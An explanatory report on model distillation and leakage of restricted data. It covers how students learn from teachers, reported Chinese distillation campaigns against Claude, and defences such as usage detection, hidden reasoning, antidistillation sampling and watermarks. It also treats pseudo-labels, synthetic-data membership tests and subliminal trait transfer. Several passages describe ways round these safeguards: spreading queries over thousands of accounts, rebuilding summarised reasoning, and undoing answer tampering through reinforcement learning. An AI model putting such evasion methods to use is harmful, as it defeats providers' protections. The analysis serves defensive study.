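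The researchers used a popular form of soft distillation called on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each token. Averaged over four models, the student of the branching teacher solved 79.1% of problems with branching patterns that neither it nor its teacher had trained on. When the teacher had nothing new to teach, the student solved 0.7%. The student of the teacher with extra tables got only 13.1% of single lookups from those tables right, and 0.5% of chains.

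The reason lies in the loss. On-policy distillation usually swaps the two models in the KL formula, which gives the reverse KL divergence,

Σᵢ pᵢ(student) · log[pᵢ(student) / pᵢ(teacher)].

Each term is now multiplied by the student's probability. If the student gives the correct digit a probability near zero, that term is also near zero, and training hardly corrects the omission. In the original (forward) version, each term is multiplied by the teacher's probability, so the loss is large when the teacher gives an answer a high probability and the student gives it a very low one. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, accuracy on the new tables rose from 11% to 54% for one model and from 33% to 94% for another.

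The paper's title is too strong for distillation in general, since forward KL did teach new knowledge. Hard distillation resembles forward KL because its loss also rises whenever the student gives a low probability to something the teacher wrote. So an outsider with query access can collect facts, but may have to ask about them one at a time.

A test with real questions had a similar result. Tang and Yang trained a teacher on 809 questions about events in 2026, and it then scored 84.6% on them. After on-policy distillation with reverse KL on the same questions, the student's score fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. In competition mathematics, distillation from a teacher that scored 43.8% raised the student's score from 17.4% to 23.9%. The mathematics test had only 201 problems, so this gain amounts to 13 more correct answers, and the student distilled from the teacher trained on the 2026 questions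 also solved four more. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the experiment with tables.

He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, found a different obstacle to learning facts. They distilled models of up to 13 billion parameters into a 1-billion-parameter student that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The student's reasoning improved faster than with ordinary training, but its factual recall improved more slowly. After those 4 trillion tokens, the student had learned 67% of the facts the teacher was most certain of and 5% of those it was least certain of, so the facts it still lacked were mostly ones the teacher didn't know well either. On the facts the teacher was least certain of, distillation pushed the student towards the right answer about half as hard as ordinary training did. When the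 student started untrained, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and recall.

A teacher model fine-tuned on a company's files might assign high probability to facts that are rare elsewhere, so this obstacle may not protect those facts, though it would protect details the teacher barely retained.

### How many examples a student needs

For some tasks, distillation needs few examples. In *Autonomous Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Graph-Based Fraud Detection* (2026), a student stopped improving after about 100 of its teacher's explanations. With the method in *LoRi* (2026), accuracy on reasoning tasks levelled off after roughly 128 examples, whatever the size of the model. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the student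 matched or beat OpenAI's o1-preview on several tests.

A thousand examples are too few to teach a model mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* argues that a model trained on that many already had the ability in its weights, and the examples brought it out. *LIMO* (2025) got strong results from a few hundred examples and makes the same argument, adding that the approach depends on the student already having the necessary knowledge.

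Specialist chemistry needed far more examples. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports that a student model's score on a chemistry benchmark rose from 19.3 to 32.5 as the number of examples grew from 50,000 to 360,000, and the gains had not levelled off by then. The researchers also used the correct answers to filter out the teacher's wrong ones. Someone without access to a drug company's data could not do this and would have to train on the teacher's mistakes too.

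Restricted data are probably closer to the chemistry case, since holders often restrict data because the information isn't available anywhere else. A public model is unlikely to have already learned toxicity measurements that one company made in its own laboratory. If so, the difference in scale helps the holder, because several hundred thousand queries would take a long time under a query limit and leave a conspicuous log, while a thousand could pass for one customer's normal use. The exception is a model whose value lies in a skill that public models nearly have, such as reading scans well. An outsider might copy that skill with relatively few queries, even if the holder needed years of private data to develop it.

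The content of the answers matters as well as their number. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a Llama model with 3 billion parameters initially solved 0.76% of a set of grade-school maths problems. Training on questions and final answers raised this to 3.43%, and training on the reasoning of commercial models raised it to between 52% and 55%. The initial score may be so low partly because the model didn't know how to present an answer, so some of the gain may have come from learning the format. On harder problems, training on final answers alone raised the score from 1% to 11%, and training on reasoning raised it only to between 12% and 16%.

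### The student's size, the questions and the refusals

More examples can't always make up for a small student. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) used a teacher that calls a model between 3 and 85 times for each problem. A student with 1.7 billion parameters stopped improving after two passes over the data. Neither more examples nor adjusting more of its weights raised it to the teacher's level, but a student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the teacher.

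*Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) reports a similar result on a narrower task, predicting which parts of a document hold readers' attention. The teacher combined the scores of five leading commercial models on 10,000 documents. Tripling the number of documents barely helped a simple student, but a student with 8 billion parameters raised the correlation with the teacher's rankings from 0.71 to 0.88. This larger student also predicted real readers about as well as the best single commercial model.

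A student must also be able to follow what the teacher writes. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave students the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and let them finish it. A model with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 71.0% of the time, and one with 4 billion succeeded 91.9% of the time. Matching a teacher's full probabilities raised the smallest student's score on Olympiad-level mathematics by 4.3 percentage points, but the 4-billion-parameter student gained nothing and one with 8 billion lost a point. Hiding the probabilities may therefore do little to hinder an outsider who starts from a capable public model.

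Busbridge and colleagues measured these limits more systematically, with models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They could predict how well a student models text from its size, the amount of text used for distillation, and how well the teacher models text. A better teacher helped only up to a point, after which students got worse because they could no longer imitate it. Some students did better than their teachers. With enough data, distillation had no advantage over ordinary training. That last result assumes the developer can get the data. Someone without access to a restricted dataset can't train on it directly, so the useful comparison is with a model that had neither the data nor a teacher trained on them.

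The choice of questions also limits what a student learns. Abilities mostly transfer where the training questions exercise them, though some traits can pass to a student through outputs that seem unrelated to them. In Tang and Yang's experiments, students of the branching teacher learned none of the new tables, and students of the teacher with extra tables didn't learn to branch. To copy a model of viral evolution, an outsider would need to know which sequences and mutations to ask about. Public sequences could supply many of these questions. It is much harder to write questions about a company's unreleased compounds without knowing their structures.

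A refusal gives the outsider no answer to train the student on, and a student trained on many refusals will mainly learn to refuse. Refusals protect a hazardous capability only if the teacher's other answers do not help the student develop it. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, found that harmless-looking outputs of a safeguarded model can increase another model's hazardous capability.

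## Distillation of commercial models by outsiders, and attempts to stop it

Anyone with an account can query a commercial chatbot, but most providers forbid customers to train rival models on the answers. In 2026, Anthropic and the US government published detailed accusations that Chinese companies had ignored such terms on a huge scale. These cases are the best public evidence on whether a company can sell query access to a model without enabling customers to copy it.

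### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic published the first report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, in February 2026. Anthropic said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. MiniMax held over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. The companies mostly wanted to copy Claude's skill at reasoning, writing code and using other software to finish a task. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other firms.

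In June, Anthropic told US senators that people linked to Alibaba had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through nearly 25,000 accounts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. By September the reported numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five.

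| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals can't be compared directly because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is less than a tenth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was more than half of Alibaba's.

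The other two companies got their exchanges indirectly, without having to query the models themselves. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors, which had collected them from people who used Claude through other companies' apps. MiniMax secretly owned a service that resold access to Claude and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that the service's purpose was to collect the exchanges.

An exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and engineering. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept some of the exchanges for training.

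The campaigns came closest to restricted data in those relayed requests. One engineer who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model revealed internal code and working login details from several large Chinese companies. A student model trained on such exchanges could memorize secrets that its teacher never trained on.

### What the US agencies added

The NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name outside China). All but StepFun also appear in Anthropic's September report. The agencies say that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core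 of how they develop models.

Some details in the advisory are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 was already public by early 2025, and GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 didn't come out until August and September of that year. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, but OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to use, so training on its outputs hardly counts as extraction. The agencies also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic describes only one campaign against Fable, by Zhipu.

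Together, the documents are good evidence that Chinese companies collected very large numbers of answers from US models. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, and the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the companies. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses and uses the cases to argue for limits on chip exports to China. None of the documents measures how much of a rival's ability came from distillation. The skills at issue, such as coding, were general ones that several other models also have.

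### The replies

The accused companies have said little. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three companies accused in February had responded by publication. In September, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report ABC News published as *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

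China's government has responded on behalf of the accused companies. After US officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3 in July, the Ministry of Commerce dismissed the accusations as lacking evidence (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It pointed out that Chinese models come out very soon after the US models they supposedly copy, and that many US companies distil Chinese models. The ministry also called the September accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). China's foreign ministry credited the country's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026) observes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry did not dispute any of the allegations about particular companies.

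The claim about US companies is true in at least one case. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, a US firm, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot publishes that model's weights, while Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret and does not sell access in China. The example supports the ministry's point that distillation is common, which the US agencies accept, but is not relevant to the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

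### How much the distillers gained

Independent researchers mostly think that distillation helps, but less than the US agencies suggest. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, judged from Anthropic's February figures that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the other two companies would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve the later stages of training meaningfully. One of Olmo 3's datasets for those stages had 20 billion tokens. At the same rate, the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to DeepSeek would come to 120 to 300 billion tokens, so the effect may no longer be negligible.

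Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation could let a company nearly match the best models with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. The reduction can be much bigger for a narrow ability. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.8% on a mathematics test, compared with 97.3% for DeepSeek-R1 itself, but only 49.1% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 71.5%.

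The main reason to think distillation matters less than it used to is the growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training favours the attempts that succeed. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that distilled data mostly provides a starting point and that the big improvements come from reinforcement learning. Beren works at Zyphra, which itself distils other companies' models. Lambert agrees in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written in the summer of 2026. He thinks distillation is most useful when a company's model enters a new field, and that a lot of work remains afterwards. He also thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected Kimi K3, which contradicts the agencies.

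Distillation can still make a large difference as a starting point for reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models on mathematics with distillation, with reinforcement learning, or with distillation followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, but the combination beat both. Distillation had increased the number of problems a student could solve at least once in many attempts, which gave reinforcement learning more successes to build on. Researchers who test a student straight after distillation may therefore underestimate how much the teacher's answers helped it.

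Nobody outside the accused companies can determine what effect, if any, Claude's answers had on their models, because that would require training the same model with and without those answers and comparing the results.

### Identity checks

A provider can try to keep distillers out by checking who its customers are. Anthropic asks customers to prove their identity when it sees signs that they are reselling access or working from a country it doesn't serve, and bans those who fail.

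Neither of Anthropic's reports gives the share of distillers that its countermeasures stop, but in several cases banned users soon regained access. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Anthropic also banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, and the operator was back within days. Checks on account holders also don't help when someone has stolen an honest customer's login.

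These checks require honest customers to hand over identity documents. They also cut off people who can't produce suitable documents or who live in excluded countries.

### Detecting unusual use

A single request rarely reveals that a user is distilling a model, so providers look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic looks for huge volumes of similar prompts targeting the same narrow skill, and for accounts that seem to act together. It caught MiniMax's first campaign this way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, it saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

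The September figures are less encouraging, because a limit on each account would not stop every campaign. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign ran at nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, which such a limit might catch. But Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests over 5,380 accounts in ten days, which is fewer than six per account per day. No sensible limit would block an account for sending six requests a day, so the provider has to work out that the accounts belong together.

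To do so, it has to store and examine everyone's requests. A hospital or drug company may want a service that keeps no record of its questions, but Anthropic found that the virologists' platform used such a service to hide what its customers asked. Some honest customers will also resemble distillers, such as a firm that runs the same prompt on thousands of similar documents. Anthropic has not said how often it bans such customers by mistake.

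### Hiding the reasoning

Many commercial models write out long reasoning before they answer. A student model can learn far more from this reasoning than from the answer alone, as it did with the grade-school maths problems in *The Distillation Game*. The makers of Claude, GPT and Gemini therefore show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

Javaheri and colleagues tested how well showing only summaries of a model's reasoning protects against distillation. In one experiment, they had a teacher's full reasoning and compared a student trained on it with a student trained on reasoning reconstructed from summaries. After reinforcement learning, the two students had improved by similar amounts, so the reconstruction didn't have to match the original to be about as useful for training. Students also improved when the researchers used summaries from three commercial models. The students were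 small and the subject was mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The result might not hold in a field where the distiller can't tell which answers are right.

Summaries of a model's reasoning make it harder for an honest user to see where the model went wrong. A provider could hide more, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and so does someone training a model on proofs. Many scientific models have no reasoning to hide. If a model returns only the probability that a compound is toxic, the nearest equivalent is to return only yes or no, which keeps a chemist from seeing how confident the model was.

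### Altering the answers

A provider can also change the answers so that they are still useful to read but worse to train on. The best-known method comes from *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). Before the model picks each token, a second model, which stands in for the unknown student, is used to estimate how much harm training on that token would do. The probability p of each token then becomes proportional to

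exp(log p / τ + λΔ),

where τ is the sampling temperature, Δ is the estimated harm and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose that τ is 1 and two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If λΔ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, the new probabilities are about 0.36 and 0.64. The model now favours the token it considered less likely, which is why the defence also makes the teacher less accurate.

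In the original tests, a teacher that still got 70% of its answers right could leave a student worse than it would have been without distillation. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) reported a loss of about 40% in the student's accuracy for a 20% loss in the teacher's. They also found that ordinary cleaning of the collected text undid part of the damage.

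Reinforcement learning undid more of the harm to the students. Javaheri and colleagues applied the method at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the students eventually performed almost as well as a student of the unaltered teacher. Only the highest strength did lasting harm, and few customers would pay for a model that had lost 86% of its accuracy. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss is probably too much for a commercial service.

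Other methods try to avoid making the model worse for honest users. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the teacher's reasoning, which made it much worse to train on without making the teacher less accurate. According to Libon and colleagues, the tests assumed a distiller who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the teacher's style, and one of its instructions has the model discuss an unrelated subject, such as cooking or music theory, before it solves the problem. The answer may still be right, but customers have to read through the unrelated text to reach it.

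According to Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, the US agencies recommend that providers alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. Distillers already test answers for signs of tampering, so a warning would defeat the purpose. But an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and would not know to complain. A programmer might catch the mistake when the code fails, but a doctor using a diagnostic model, or a chemist deciding which compounds to test, might act on an altered prediction. This defence therefore seems a poor fit for most models trained on medical or scientific data.

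### Watermarks that pass to the student

A watermark can provide evidence of distillation, though it does not stop it. The provider adds a pattern to the teacher's answers that readers are unlikely to notice. A student trained on enough of these answers picks up the pattern, and the provider can query the student to test for it. Ma and colleagues embedded watermarks by rewriting the teacher's reasoning and detected them reliably in students, with essentially no false alarms.

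This does little harm to honest users if the answers stay correct. It is harder to know what a detected watermark proves, because people post chatbot answers all over the web, and a developer could train on watermarked text without ever having opened an account. Lambert notes that some Chinese models' answers identify them as Claude, and he takes this as a sign that they were trained on its outputs, but it is little evidence of how their developers got those outputs. A good watermark test would have to show that a model was trained on more watermarked text than its developer could have collected by accident.

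Watermarks are also harder to use in narrow models, because a one-word output such as "toxic" has no room for the hidden pattern that a paragraph of reasoning could carry. The model's holder could plant a few wrong predictions and look for them in a suspected copy, but honest users would get those errors too. Even a conclusive match comes only after the copying, which may be soon enough for a company that wants damages but is too late to contain a hazardous capability.

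### Guarding a narrow model with few users

The cases suggest that a model trained on restricted data would be much easier to guard than a public chatbot, because a hospital or drug company could limit it to a few dozen users it knows by name. But copying one narrow ability takes far fewer answers from the model than copying Claude would. Nobody has tested this argument directly.

There is some evidence that limiting access helps. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not open to the general public. But the companies it accuses had easier targets. Zhipu first tried to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills, then switched to an older Claude model and another US company's model because Fable's safeguards made the results worse. Someone who wants predictions based on one drug company's private measurements has no other model to switch to, and so has more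 reason to persist.

Other evidence suggests vetting can fail. In February, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because these were the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. These routes are for applicants who seem to deserve access, and a hospital would choose its outside users on the same basis.

The number of queries matters at least as much as the number of users. The specialist chemistry student was still improving at 360,000 examples, which is about three hours of Alibaba's traffic at its peak. Suppose instead that a drug company allows each of its 20 vetted users 100 queries a day. One dishonest user would need almost ten years to collect 360,000 answers, and all 20 acting together would need six months. If the student needs only 1,000 examples, as some reasoning models did, one user could collect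 them in ten days within the limit.

A limit of 100 queries a day could also make the model useless for its main purpose, because chemists use such models to screen libraries that may contain hundreds of thousands of compounds. A single legitimate run could produce as many labelled examples as a distiller would want. The drug company can check who asked for the run, but it can't tell from the queries what will happen to the answers; SenseTime, for example, got its transcripts from people who had only wanted to use Claude.

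## Labels and synthetic datasets made by models trained on restricted data

A chemist who runs a drug company's model on a library of public compounds gets a table that pairs each compound with a prediction. Researchers call such predictions pseudo-labels because a model supplied them instead of a person or an experiment. Anyone who obtains the table can train a new model on it, combine it with other data or pass it on. They can do this without querying the company's model, even if the company has deleted it.

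A model can also generate synthetic data, such as artificial emails or patient notes. Either kind of dataset can circulate freely because it isn't supposed to contain any of the original records.

### How errors pass from the labels to the student

Suppose a company measures the heat stability of 20,000 enzymes, trains a predictor on the measurements, and uses it to label a million enzyme sequences from a public database. The company publishes the labels, and a university group trains its own model on them without ever seeing the measurements.

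The quality of the group's model depends on two correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Say that the labels L correlate 0.8 with the true stability T, and that the student's outputs S correlate 0.9 with the labels. If the student's departures from the labels contain no further information about the truth, then

r(S,T) = r(S,L) · r(L,T) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The general formula has a second term for whatever information those departures do contain:

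r(S,T) = r(S,L) · r(L,T) + c · √[(1 − r(S,L)²)(1 − r(L,T)²)].

Here c is the partial correlation between the student's outputs and the truth, controlling for the labels. In this example the student's correlation with the truth is 0.72 + 0.26c, which is above 0.72 if the student's departures from the labels tend to correct errors and below 0.72 if they tend to add new ones.

Random errors in the labels harm a student model less than systematic ones, because the student can't predict them and, with a million examples, learns the average pattern instead. If random errors explain the whole gap between the student and the labels, the student's correlation with the truth is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, which is higher than that of the labels. This is more likely when several models made the labels, because their separate errors partly cancel. A single model tends to make systematic errors, such as overrating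 every enzyme from heat-loving bacteria. A student can learn these errors as easily as real patterns, and it learns them better with more labels.

The company would have measured the correlation of 0.8 on enzymes like those in its laboratory. For enzyme families it never tested, the labels might correlate only 0.4 with the truth, and the student would then reach about 0.36. A database of a million sequences will include many such families, and the university group may be unable to tell which they are.

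### Drug companies that share labels instead of data

Competing drug companies in the MELLODDY project deliberately shared what their models had learned by exchanging model updates, but they could have exchanged labels instead. *Federated Learning for Computationally-Constrained Heterogeneous Devices* (2023) describes FedMD, a method in which each participant trains a model on a public dataset and then on its own private data. Each participant then uses its model to label the public items, and the participants pool and average the labels. The labels transmit what the models learned from the private data, without anyone sharing model weights.

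Guha reports a trial of a similar method with 11 drug companies. Each company used its private model to predict how widely a drug spreads from a rat's blood into its tissues, and together they labeled about 133,000 public compounds. A student model trained on those labels had a typical error of 0.51 on a separate set of test compounds, while the companies' own models had errors between 0.47 and 0.61. An outsider with the labels could therefore have built a better model than the weakest company's, though not as good as the best company's.

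Lhasa Limited, which develops software for predicting toxicity, ran a similar project with eight large drug companies to predict which compounds block hERG, a channel in heart cells whose blockage can disturb the heartbeat. The developers expected the student to beat the average teacher because the companies' knowledge was diverse and complementary (Lhasa Limited, *From Private Data to Shared Knowledge*, 2023). Fowkes, Sartini and colleagues found that it did better than that, beating every model trained on a single source (*Aligning data from public and proprietary sources to develop federated QSAR models*, 2023). These researchers work at Lhasa, so an outside test would be more convincing.

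Companies seem most willing to publish such labels where they don't compete. Sabnis and Delaunois (2025) make this point in *Data-driven federated learning in drug discovery with knowledge distillation*, which announces a related method called FLuID. A prediction that a compound is bad for the heart helps everyone avoid the same failure, but few companies would publish labels for the disease target they are working on.

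In these projects, only predictions for public compounds left each company, but these may still reveal a little about the private records. Some of the public compounds will also be in a company's private data, and membership attacks like those of Krüger and colleagues might identify them. Averaging the labels of 11 companies should make such attacks harder and hide which company had tested a compound.

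### Whether labels can replace the measurements

Labels can't contain more information about the private measurements than the model that produced them had learned. This limitation matters more as methods improve. Suppose that in five years a new type of model could reach a correlation of 0.9 with true enzyme stability if trained on the original 20,000 measurements. The company can train that model, but the university group has only the old model's labels. A more capable student will mostly reproduce those labels more faithfully, including their systematic errors, and would reach 0.8 if it reproduced them perfectly.

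A student can exceed this ceiling by averaging out random errors or learning from several teachers. In image recognition, Google researchers had a simple model label images, then trained a series of increasingly complex students, which became more accurate and robust than standard models. But those students also trained on the original labelled images. An outsider has no equivalent for restricted data, and would need new measurements. A few hundred might be enough to find and correct an error like the one about heat-loving bacteria, at a small fraction of the cost of measuring 20,000 enzymes.

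The group would also need measurements to test its model. If it tests the model on pseudo-labels held back from training, a student that has copied the teacher's errors will get a high score.

Someone who wants a model about as good as the company's current one may therefore have little use for the restricted data once the labels are public. The measurements keep much of their value for building better models later, but the company gives away some of that value each time it publishes labels from an improved model.

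### Predicted protein structures

The best-known training sets made from a model's predictions came from AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. AlphaFold 2 was itself trained on public data. In 2022, researchers at Meta used it to predict structures for 12 million sequences, far more structures than laboratories had determined by experiment. They then trained a model on these predictions to do the reverse and propose sequences that would fold into a given structure.

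Google DeepMind has tried to limit such uses of its later models. Its request form for *AlphaFold 3* offers the weights free for non-commercial use. Users may publish the structures they predict but may not use them to train similar structure-prediction models. The training restriction is broader for AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of genetic variants. Under the *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, users may not train any machine learning model on its output unless the terms expressly permit it. Anyone who republishes AlphaGenome output must also attach a conspicuous notice of the terms.

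Once the predictions leave DeepMind's control, it depends on everyone who copies them to also copy the notice restricting their use. Each copy of the AlphaFold 3 weights contains a unique identifier, which could help DeepMind trace a leaked copy, but the request form describes no such mark for predicted structures. A developer who finds a few thousand structures in a public collection might not know which model predicted them. A company could put similar terms on its enzyme labels, but it would have the same difficulty, and a court might still have to decide whether the terms bind someone who never agreed to them.

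### A nuclear classifier built from a shareable list

Holders of restricted data can also pass on part of what they know without training a model on it. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) knows a lot about how to recognize dangerous questions about nuclear weapons, and much of that knowledge is classified. Anthropic has to protect its users' conversations with Claude. In 2025, the NNSA and Anthropic announced a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into concerning and benign ones.

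NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. The agency used what they learned to prepare a list of risk indicators at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could access. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples the NNSA supplied. It ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the agency. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

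Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) says Anthropic used the artificial prompts to train the classifier as well as to test it, but Anthropic describes them only as tests. In both accounts, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators, some example prompts and its verdicts on the results. Officials could review all of this before releasing it, which nobody can do with what a model has learned from classified files. The classifier still reflects some of the agency's judgement, and someone who could query it without limit might work out part of the list from what it flags.

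The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning artificial prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear*. The three percentages imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning, so only about 80 were benign if the total was close to 300. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of benign conversations could still classify all 80 correctly.

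In use, the classifier wrongly flagged harmless conversations about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. Anthropic recognized them as harmless only after another system had reviewed them together with other flagged conversations. Artificial prompts had protected users' privacy, but Anthropic found that real conversations were less clear-cut, so the prompts were a poorer test of the classifier.

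### What synthetic text reveals about its source

Synthetic text is usually meant to resemble the private text closely so that outsiders can use it instead. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested how much such text reveals about the original records. They planted 12 copies each of about 500 canaries in a dataset of film reviews or news articles, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on it, and had the model write a synthetic dataset the same size as the original. They then ran a membership test on the canaries using only the synthetic text.

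The best version of the test counts how often each pair of neighbouring words occurs in the synthetic text and uses the counts to calculate the canary's probability. It divides this by the average probability from the synthetic datasets of four shadow models, two of which were trained on the canary. The researchers compared the results with those of an attacker who can query the fine-tuned model and see its probabilities. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

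| Dataset | Type of canary | Score with access to the model | Score with synthetic text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Real reviews | 0.911 | 0.741 |
| Film reviews | Unusual text | 0.999 | 0.620 |
| News | Real articles | 0.993 | 0.676 |
| News | Unusual text | 0.996 | 0.654 |

Unusual canaries were the easiest to detect in the model but the hardest to detect in the synthetic text. When the canaries were close to random words, the test on the synthetic text did no better than guessing. The model had memorized them, but it rarely wrote anything like them when prompted for a film review. Publishing only synthetic text therefore seems to protect the most unusual records best, though they are the ones most at risk when outsiders can query the model.

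Records that are only partly unusual may be less safe than wholly unusual ones. With film reviews, the canaries that were easiest to detect in the synthetic text began with 30 words of a real review and ended in unusual text. The ordinary opening made the model more likely to write something similar, and the unusual ending made the canary easier to memorize. The results for news were less consistent. Many clinical notes also have a standard opening followed by details specific to one patient.

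The leak was weak in all these tests. A canary had to occur 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the synthetic text as it was from the model. Even with 16 copies of each canary, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of absent canaries found only 4% to 10% of those that were present. The researchers gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage by training the four shadow models on the real dataset.

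The evidence that a model had trained on a canary was in small changes to how often words occurred together, which someone reading the synthetic text would not have noticed. In the film-review data, an average of 4.9 four-word sequences from a canary appeared when the model had trained on that canary, compared with 4.1 when it had not.

In June 2026, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, introduced a much more sensitive test, which uses a second language model to gather these small changes. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on Enron emails containing 3,000 canaries, each repeated ten times, and had it write 100,000 synthetic emails. They then took a fresh copy of Gemma 3, trained it on the synthetic emails, and calculated for each canary x

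s(x) = log P(x | copy trained on synthetic emails) − log P(x | original Gemma 3).

A high score means that training made the canary more likely. The researchers compared the scores of the planted canaries with those of 3,000 similar ones they had left out. The scores separated the two groups far better than counting pairs of words did, because a canary can slightly affect thousands of emails without closely resembling any of them.

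The second model could also reproduce some of the text. Given the first 50 tokens of a canary, it produced the next ten exactly or almost exactly more often for the planted canaries than for the others. Someone who had only the published emails and knew how a private email began might therefore recover part of the rest.

Releasing only synthetic emails still protected the canaries much better than releasing the model would have. That comparison is for one size of synthetic dataset, so a data holder who publishes more text can't assume the same protection. The canaries made up 6.4% of the training data, and the main results are for training without differential privacy.

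### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Mitchell and colleagues suspect that their result is related to subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from seemingly unrelated data. Alex Cloud and other researchers described this in 2025. They instructed a model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded every answer that contained anything else. When they fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the numbers, it named the owl as its favourite animal more often than before. They got similar results with code and written reasoning.

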